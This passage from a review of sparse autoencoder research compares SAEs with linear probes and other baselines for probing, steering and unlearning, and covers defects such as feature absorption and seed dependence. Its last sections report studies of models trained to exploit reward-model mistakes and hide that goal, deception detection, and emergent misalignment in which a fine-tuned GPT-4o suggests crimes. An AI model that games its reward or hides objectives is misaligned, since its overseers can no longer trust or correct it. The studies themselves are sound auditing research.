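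Some of the researchers' choices favoured SAEs. When there were very few training examples, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and the researchers then chose the SAE probe. They also used test scores to decide which SAEs to use and how many latents to keep, which a practitioner couldn't do. On the other hand, offering several SAE probes at once makes it more likely that one does well on the validation data by luck. But the SAE probes also did worse on average when the researchers compared them directly with the baseline.

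The study's averages don't support Smith and colleagues' summary that SAEs have an advantage when labels are highly corrupted, but the results on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, do to some extent. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent, which seemed to respond to bad grammar, repeatedly conflicted with the labels and often looked right. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and far more often than logistic regression. This is because a probe trained on wrong labels learns some of the mistakes, while an SAE is trained without labels. But over all the sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly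 labelled ones.

### A latent for living rooms

DeepMind's experiment left open whether sparse probes fail because they pick up spurious latents or because the SAE has learned the relevant concepts badly. The tests on OOD data help answer this. Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which SAE probes had generalised poorly. For each task, they had one language model describe the eight best latents and another rank them by relevance to the task, then dropped the least relevant ones. Sam Marks had proposed a similar test, but with a person choosing the latents.

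Dropping latents raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on the third. Both gains were small compared with the drop in the probes' performance on OOD data, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem.

One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One SAE latent seemed to fit the task, with an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English data, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on the OOD data, which was in French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. It therefore represented something narrower than its label, which described it as standing for mentions of living rooms. The model's ranking of latents was also unreliable. It placed a latent for laboratory equipment last, yet on the French data that latent had a slightly higher AUROC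 than the living-room latent.

These results suggest that the SAE's concepts were at least part of the problem, though three tasks are too few to be sure. It is also unclear whether a better SAE would have helped. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using a smaller Gemma 2 model. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. They also concede that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give only a mild advantage in probing.

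### Anthropic's exception and the attention probe

One comparison, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, had favoured SAEs. Anthropic researchers led by Trenton Bricken published it in October 2024, using a synthetic dataset to study the detection of biological misuse. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes had a slight advantage because the researchers took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt before training the classifier. This let the probe respond to evidence scattered over many tokens.

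Kantamneni and colleagues objected to the baseline. The Anthropic team had taken the maximum of each raw activation entry across the prompt, as it had for the latents. This makes much less sense for a single activation entry than for a latent, which is supposed to mean something by itself. Concepts are mixtures of many entries, and taking each entry's maximum separately combines values from unrelated tokens.

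They built a better baseline, an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read as well as what to look for. Write x_t for the activations at token t. The probe has two learned directions, q and v, and computes

$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

The weights a_t add up to one and are largest for the tokens that best match q, so the probe detects v mainly at those tokens. On a random sample of the datasets, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Using each latent's highest value across the text raised this win rate to 19.6%. Adding the attention probe to the baselines lowered it to 8.7%.

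So more than half of the apparent gain came from a weak baseline. This doesn't refute the Anthropic result, because Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to the biology dataset and couldn't run an attention probe on it. That dataset may be one of the few on which SAE probes do outperform the baselines. Jack Gallifant and colleagues also reported positive results for SAE probes in early 2025, using safety-related datasets, but they compared SAE probes that read every token with baselines that read only one.

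Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, also tried to detect deceptive behaviour with SAE probes shortly before the DeepMind announcement. Smith and colleagues report that linear probes did better there too.

### AxBench: steering with labelled latents

Steering and probing test different things, since a direction that is excellent for recognising a concept can be useless for making a model write about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with a range of other methods on both tasks. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer.

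In the steering test, a model answered everyday instructions while the researchers pushed it towards an unrelated concept. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

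Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, with an average score of 0.894. LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. SAEs scored 0.165, lower than difference-in-means at 0.239. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds the result to the model's activations. Given labelled examples, this takes almost no computation. SAEs did better than the linear probe's direction, which scored 0.098 at steering despite being among the best at detection.

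Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website where the Gemma Scope latents have labels written by a language model. They then steered towards each label using the latent it was attached to. If the label was wrong, the SAE would probably fail to steer towards that concept even if another latent in the dictionary represented it.

To be fairer to SAEs, AxBench also used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept. In the detection test, this raised the SAEs' average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, not far below the linear probe's 0.940. Most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection therefore came from the latents' labels. The improved result is less impressive than it sounds, though, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. In the steering test, picking latents this way lowered the score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

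Wu and colleagues attributed the SAEs' poor performance at least partly to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Anyone who relied on *AxBench* in March 2025 could therefore have known that its conclusion about steering was provisional.

### How another choice of latents changed the result

Two months after the DeepMind decision, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov explained in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) why picking the best detector hadn't helped. They distinguished latents that respond to the model's input from latents that affect its output, and found that few do both. In Gemma 2, input latents are common in the first half of the layers and output latents in the last third. A latent's label usually describes the texts on which it is active, not its effect on the output.

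One of their examples is a latent in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary". Adding a little of its direction had no effect, and adding a lot made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" but doesn't respond to it. Adding its direction at the right strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

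Arad and colleagues' "output score" identifies the second kind without labelled data. First, they multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word predictions, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", increase the latent's strength by a large amount, and find which of those 20 tokens now ranks highest among the predictions. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and the model gives it probability p, its value is

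$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The output score is this value minus the same quantity without steering. The "hair" latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005.

They then repeated the *AxBench* test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out latents whose output score fell below a threshold. The table shows their results alongside those of Wu and colleagues. LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' method, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples.

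| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

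The improvement over the original SAE scores is about threefold, but the choice of latents accounts for only part of it. Before filtering out any latents, Arad and colleagues' scores were already 1.5 times those of Wu and colleagues at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31. Filtering then multiplied their scores by 1.9 and 1.2, respectively. Some of the remaining improvement may come from how the two groups set the steering strength. Wu and colleagues scaled it to the latent's highest recorded value, while Arad and colleagues describe scaling it to the value of the most active latent on the prompt.

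The filtered scores also cover fewer concepts. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of a sample of latents from all layers, and a threshold of 0.1 is stricter. The 0.546 is an average over only the concepts for which the SAE has a good steering latent, while the scores for prompting and fine-tuning cover all 500. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't leave that concept out when the SAE lacks a good latent for it.

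In the abstract of the November 2025 conference version, Arad and colleagues wrote that filtered SAEs matched existing supervised methods. Judging by their figures from May, filtered SAEs matched some of these methods but not LoReFT. The results still correct *AxBench* by showing that SAEs can steer much better than its scores suggested and can beat difference-in-means on this test. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the SAEs.

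### Steering comparisons since then

Later work has confirmed that the choice of latents matters a great deal, but hasn't settled how to choose them. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, a 2025 paper, found a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between interpretability and steering success. This means roughly that the more interpretable of two sparse autoencoders is also better at steering about 65% of the time. The paper proposes choosing latents by how much they change the model's next-token predictions, and reports that this improves steering by 52.5% over Arad and colleagues' output score on three models.

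In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replaced the automatic labels with ones based on human tags. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". They then steered with up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. For several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Using the output score helped only a little, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better labels.

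Some of the gain may have come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, and the authors suggest that the model understood the new ones better. But simpler labels alone wouldn't explain why the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since chat models learn in training to follow instructions. They also call steering a form of "controlled damage", better suited to research than to products.

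In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and Zou steered with many latents at once. They compared four existing rules for choosing the latents against two methods that don't use SAEs: a difference of average activations and a linear probe's direction. On Llama 2 7B, the best SAE method made the model's output less toxic in 80.8% of cases, compared with 71.4% for the better baseline. In a test of steering sentiment, the figures were 65.6% and 47.6%. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE methods led only slightly on these two tasks. On a third task, which tested whether the model relied on its own knowledge or on a text that contradicted it, the best SAE method scored 59.8% and the difference of averages scored 60.3%.

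The rule that did best at steering sentiment on Llama did worst of the four on Gemma. Liu and colleagues also replaced half of a rule's top 100 latents with latents picked at random from slightly further down its ranking, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original. Their own method, which adds latents whose directions are similar to those already chosen, raised most scores by one or two percentage points. Researchers evidently still lack a reliable way to choose latents for steering. These comparisons also provide little evidence about newer models, since the two from 2026 used Gemma 2, which dates from 2024, and the older Llama 2.

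### Unlearning and regular expressions

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities alone. SAEs seemed well suited to this because a researcher could find the latents for a dangerous subject and fix their value whenever they became active. Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried this in October 2024 with knowledge about biological weapons. According to Kantamneni and colleagues' summary, it was less effective than existing unlearning methods. Smith and colleagues, however, saw promise in using SAEs for unlearning in image generators.

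The clearest success against a baseline also involved suppressing something. In December 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in its code. With few labelled examples available, switching off SAE latents worked better than the baselines. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method suppressed regular expressions better without doing more damage elsewhere.

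Smith and colleagues gave this result little weight because they considered the task niche and the concept easy for an SAE to capture. Discounting it is reasonable when judging whether SAEs will transform the field, but less so when judging whether they are ever the best tool, because a company that wants to suppress a simple habit in a model may well have few labelled examples.

### Removing gender from a classifier

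SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues published in 2024, addresses a problem that an ordinary probe can't solve by itself. Suppose that in a set of short biographies, every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier trained to tell the two professions apart may learn gender instead, and nobody could detect the mistake from the data. With SHIFT, a person examines the latents that the classifier depends on and switches off those that concern gender. This requires no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks knew of only one other technique that could work under those conditions, a type of network that bases its predictions on concepts people have named in advance.

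By March 2025, however, he was citing a much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, that also did well on this task. He conceded that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. But he still thought interpretability could solve the general problem. Deleting words works for gender because a short list of words reveals it. It would not work for one of his other examples, determining whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the human believes, because no particular words mark the difference.

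A reader of the announcement doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because the considerable work that interpretability takes could go into collecting data that separate the two explanations. That is obviously right for nurses and professors, since one could look for biographies of male nurses. Marks's argument depends on cases where such data can't be collected, and the biographies are not one of them. SHIFT therefore remains a good argument for a use of SAEs that nobody had properly tested by March 2025.

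### What SAEBench added

Several of these tasks became part of SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen and others released in December 2024. It includes SHIFT, sparse probing, the unlearning task, and a test for a known fault in how SAEs divide up concepts. Developers could use it to check whether a design that did better on reconstruction and sparsity also did better on other measures. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from this project to compare eight designs.

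A benchmark of this kind can rank SAEs without showing that they are worth using. One SAE may remove gender bias better than another, but deleting words may still be a better choice than using either.

### How independent the failures were

By March 2025, SAEs had performed worse than baselines at probing, steering and unlearning, but these results overlapped in the models and SAEs tested. DeepMind's experiment, most of the work by Kantamneni and colleagues and all of the work by Wu and colleagues used Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs. A flaw specific to those SAEs could have caused failures in all three studies.

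Several of these studies also share authors with each other and with the DeepMind announcement. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan both signed the announcement and co-wrote the study of 113 datasets, with Nanda as its main senior author. Arthur Conmy, another signatory, co-wrote the unlearning study. He and his two co-authors also worked on SAEBench, as did Nanda and Marks. Wu and colleagues were a separate group, mostly at Stanford, but they thank Nanda for advice on choosing latents. Some of the parallel work that the DeepMind team cited in support of its decision was therefore by its own members.

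This overlap is a reason to count the results as fewer independent findings than they seem, but it doesn't suggest a bias against SAEs. The DeepMind researchers had built Gemma Scope and would have benefited if SAEs had done well. Wu and colleagues, however, had more to gain if SAEs did poorly, since their paper introduced a rival method that performed much better than SAEs.

Some of the evidence came from SAEs outside Gemma Scope, so a flaw in Gemma Scope can't explain it. In 2024, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger found that SAE latents were worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography in GPT-2 small, a much older model. Their study isn't fully independent of *AxBench*, which Geiger later co-wrote. More importantly, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main probing tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs of a different design that another group had trained. SAE probes again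 gave no advantage with plentiful data, scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat their OOD tests on Llama, because of the extra work involved, although OOD data were where the DeepMind team had expected SAEs to win. Their tests on eight OOD datasets and DeepMind's test on harmful requests used the same model and SAE family, so the two sets of OOD results are closer to one finding than to two independent ones.

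## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders find a model's real concepts

An SAE can do worse than a linear probe because SAEs are a poor way to find concepts or because someone trained that SAE badly, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. Other researchers examined the dictionaries directly instead of using downstream tasks. For example, they tested whether a latent responds every time its concept appears and whether a second training run finds the same latents. Most of the main results appeared between September 2024 and February 2025, before the DeepMind decision.

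More latents or training data might fix a defect in an SAE, or researchers might have to change the loss. But if a model has no definite list of concepts, improving SAEs won't find one. Smith and colleagues found these three cases very hard to tell apart, and most of the defects below fit more than one.

### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track a word's first letter, because a model's knowledge of spelling is easy to check. One Gemma Scope latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to stand for "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word and a linear probe detects the S.

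On "short", a latent for that word is active instead of the main "starts with S" latent. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling. Chanin and colleagues use the term feature absorption for cases like this, where a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's function.

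Minimising the SAE's loss can cause this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the activations on the word "short" are their sum. If each latent points along one concept's direction, both must be active at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the sum alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, so the second dictionary has the lower loss even though its "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short".

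Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a toy model with four concepts and four latents. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it, so training wider ones would make it worse.

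*SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark paper, describes how a "starts with S" latent might work on 95% of the relevant words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Anyone who labels latents by reading the texts on which they are most active would miss such gaps. These gaps could be dangerous in a latent for deception. Absorption is also one way DeepMind's SAEs could have learned the concepts behind harmful intent badly.

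Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues described in a 2025 paper, change the loss to discourage absorption. They contain several nested dictionaries, and each must reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" one. If the first latent stays off on "short", the small dictionary's squared error on that word rises from about 1 to 2. With λ at 0.1, absorption reduces the penalty by only about 0.06, so it no longer lowers the total loss. This reasoning works only if the general concept ends up in a smaller dictionary than the specific one. Still, absorption looks more like a fixable defect than a fundamental one, because it comes from a particular loss that researchers can change.

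### Different seeds, different latents

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a model had a definite list of concepts and SAEs found it, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (January 2025). They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

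SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, SAEs shared 42%. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

Latents that appeared in only one run were less interpretable on average, but some had good labels. For example, one run produced a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar latent in the other run had a vague label about characters inside longer words, and that label predicted the latent's activity poorly. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another run would have produced.

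Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents reduced it. SAEs with the original penalty on total strength overlapped more than newer designs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Seed dependence is therefore partly due to design, although the trend towards larger dictionaries was making it worse. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so comparisons between those SAEs may make latents look more reproducible than they are.

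Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a less discouraging explanation. In their tests, the latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The other latents were individually unreliable, but together they occupied regions of activation space that did recur. Two SAEs may therefore find the same region and divide it up differently.

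Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct latents from several runs to build SAEs that were more stable and explained as much of the variation. This is useful for getting reproducible results, but agreement between SAEs doesn't show that the model itself divides the region in that way.

### Reconstruction error and massive activations

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but every size tried has left some error. Anthropic's largest SAE of 2024, with 34 million latents, may have missed as much as 35% of the variation in the activations. DeepMind's probe on reconstructed activations suggests that such errors are not just noise.

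The usual measure, the share of variation explained, can also hide much of an SAE's error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activation entries are enormous on certain tokens. These entries help the model direct its attention, but they also place up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction scores very well even if it reproduces everything else badly. On Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. Only about 0.11% of the total variation lies outside that direction, so missing a third of it lowers the score by only about 0.04 percentage points.

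The dominant direction also explains some of the disagreement between seeds. Many SAEs rebuild it from several latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Each run produces a different set of these latents. Switching one off upsets the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, so the latent looks very important. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

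Delisle and Tan's repair, the "bypass", removes the dominant direction from the activations before they enter the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% on the other models. Even with the bypass, only 44–68% of latents across the whole dictionary recurred.

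Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 latents for each of four text-classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. The bypass changed the probes' average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. The latents that matter most to the model's predictions had become far more reproducible, but they were no more useful for these tasks.

The repair would probably not have changed DeepMind's decision either. Most of the evidence against SAEs came from Gemma 2, which has little of this problem. On the two Gemma 2 models that Delisle and Tan tested, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents already recurred without the bypass. In the released Gemma Scope SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was typically almost as large as the total error.

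On GPT-2, adding a penalty on total strength to one of the newer designs also solved most of the problem, raising the share of top latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. The earliest SAEs had such a penalty. Some later designs dropped it and did better on the standard curve, which doesn't measure whether latents are reproducible.

### Plausible latents from random networks

Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs came from how sensible their latents looked. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested how much this proves in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, erasing everything the models had learned, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well each label predicted where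 its latent was active.

For many of the models, SAEs scored similarly on trained and random networks. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the two sets of curves overlapped, while a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance. A good average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The scores for trained and random networks may be similar because language already consists of many rare, distinct items, and a random network preserves enough of that structure for an SAE to recover it.

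The latents from trained and random networks did differ. Those from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers", while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, such as a group of terms about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this spread and found that it distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the interpretability score had not done. They stress that SAEs may well capture more from a trained model than from a random one. The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and was later retitled to attribute the problem to the metrics.

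Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of check a year later, after the DeepMind decision, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations with only 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 concepts from a known list of 3,200. They gave four SAE designs the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%.

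This is a hard test, with 32 times as many concepts as dimensions. In an easier test with twice as many concepts as dimensions, Heap and colleagues had recovered nearly all the concepts using a suitable sparsity penalty. TopK also recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 concepts when all were equally common, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only three. The choice of design can therefore greatly affect how many concepts are recovered, although TopK showed no similar advantage on real activations.

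Using real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that restricted part of the network to random values or values close to them. One kept the latents' directions random, and another kept the encoder weights random. The third, "soft-frozen" version let each direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing uses a single latent, and causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

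| SAE | Variation explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored about 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The claim in the paper's abstract that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. In the paper's statistical tests, across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

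The soft-frozen version is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that the SAE has learned, which is high for a space with 2,304 dimensions. The soft-frozen version's encoder, which determines when each latent is active, was trained without restrictions. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

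The results show that a fairly high score on these measures, which researchers had used to argue for SAEs, is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

### No single correct dictionary size

Someone training an SAE has to decide how many latents it should have. If a model had a definite list of concepts, an SAE with enough latents might find them all, and adding more would change little. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (February 2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further.

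To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents duplicated what the smaller SAE already had and made its reconstruction worse. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE must have been missing information that the larger one captured.

But larger dictionaries also combine concepts that smaller ones represent separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can assign one to each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can assign one to each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE, although its latents contain no additional information.

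Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of the first one's latents. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs. A larger SAE therefore adds some concepts that a smaller one leaves out, but merges others into single latents. Leask and colleagues concluded that no size is correct for every purpose, and recommended trying several and keeping whichever suits the task.

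### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, first author of the DeepMind announcement, had questioned whether a model has a definite list of features in a 2024 essay, *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. The weak form of the hypothesis is that many concepts have their own directions in a model's activations. The success of linear probes and steering supports it. The strong form is that such features make up everything the model represents, so a complete list of them would describe the model completely. Paulo and Belrose cite Smith for the point that hoping to list every feature seems to assume there is a unique, objective way to split up a network. Finding even millions of features doesn't establish that such a split exists.

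An older example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how the strong form could fail. A chess program may habitually bring its queen out early, and its opponents may learn to expect this, although nothing in the program represents that aim. The habit comes from how its other rules interact. If a language model's tendency to flatter people arose in a similar way, someone could inspect every latent and find none for flattery.

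If the strong hypothesis is wrong, Olah's hope of ruling out a kind of behaviour by checking every feature would fail even with a perfect SAE. Repairs such as Matryoshka SAEs and pooling across seeds would still be worthwhile, but they would make the description of the model more convenient rather than bring it closer to the true one, so researchers would have to judge a dictionary by what it helps them do.

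The diagnostics don't prove that the hypothesis is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial data from a fixed list of concepts, and most of the SAEs still missed more than 90% of it. Disagreement between SAEs trained on real models could likewise mean that a list exists but current training methods can't find it. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist and suggested looking for them with other methods.

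By March 2025, good evidence showed that scaling up existing SAEs would not produce the complete list of a model's concepts. Larger dictionaries had more absorption, were less consistent across seeds and merged more concepts. This removed much of the case for a very large investment, which had depended on the strong hope of finding that list, but it was not a reason to stop using SAEs for more modest purposes. The latent for question marks helped the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data, and would have done so even if another seed or a larger dictionary had divided up punctuation differently.

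## Use on real models: discovering the unexpected and auditing

SAEs should have their greatest advantage with dangers that nobody has thought of, since nobody can train a probe for those. An investigator can read through a model's active latents and look for surprises, which is how the DeepMind team came across the question-mark latent. SAEs still have to be compared with other ways of finding such dangers, such as talking to the model, reading its outputs and searching its training data.

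### A goal planted in a model

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a fault that other researchers have planted in a model. Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others described the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's announcement. The fault concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a chatbot can learn to give answers that score well but that people don't want.

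*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams investigated a model that exploited such mistakes and hid this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

SAEs deserve some of the credit. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, the Google DeepMind team listed the extraction of a hidden goal among the discoveries for which SAEs had been useful. But the team also cautioned that the investigators in the game had a dataset that included the obviously suspicious documents used to plant the goal, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Semantic search ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query, so an auditor can use it to find the right documents without looking inside the model.

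AI agents can replay the game, unlike human teams that already know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), researchers gave an agent chat, data analysis and interpretability tools and had it play the same game repeatedly. It found the objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model suggested packing bottled water.

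Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning the game. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent's success rates may be somewhat inflated.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a real audit. A goal that arises by accident during training has no document describing it, so semantic search would have less to find and SAEs would be relatively more valuable. But training a model on documents about one odd goal may make the related concepts unusually prominent in its activations, which would also make them easier for an SAE to detect. In March 2025, this was one success on one artificial model. It was a good reason to keep SAEs available for audits, as the DeepMind team did, but not enough to support the hopes behind the 2024 investment.

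### Persona features

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Three months after the DeepMind decision, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for the cause in the company's model GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, a version they had fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

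Their method, called model diffing, compares a model before and after fine-tuning. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents and recorded each latent's average activity on 44 test questions in both versions. They then ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased and steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

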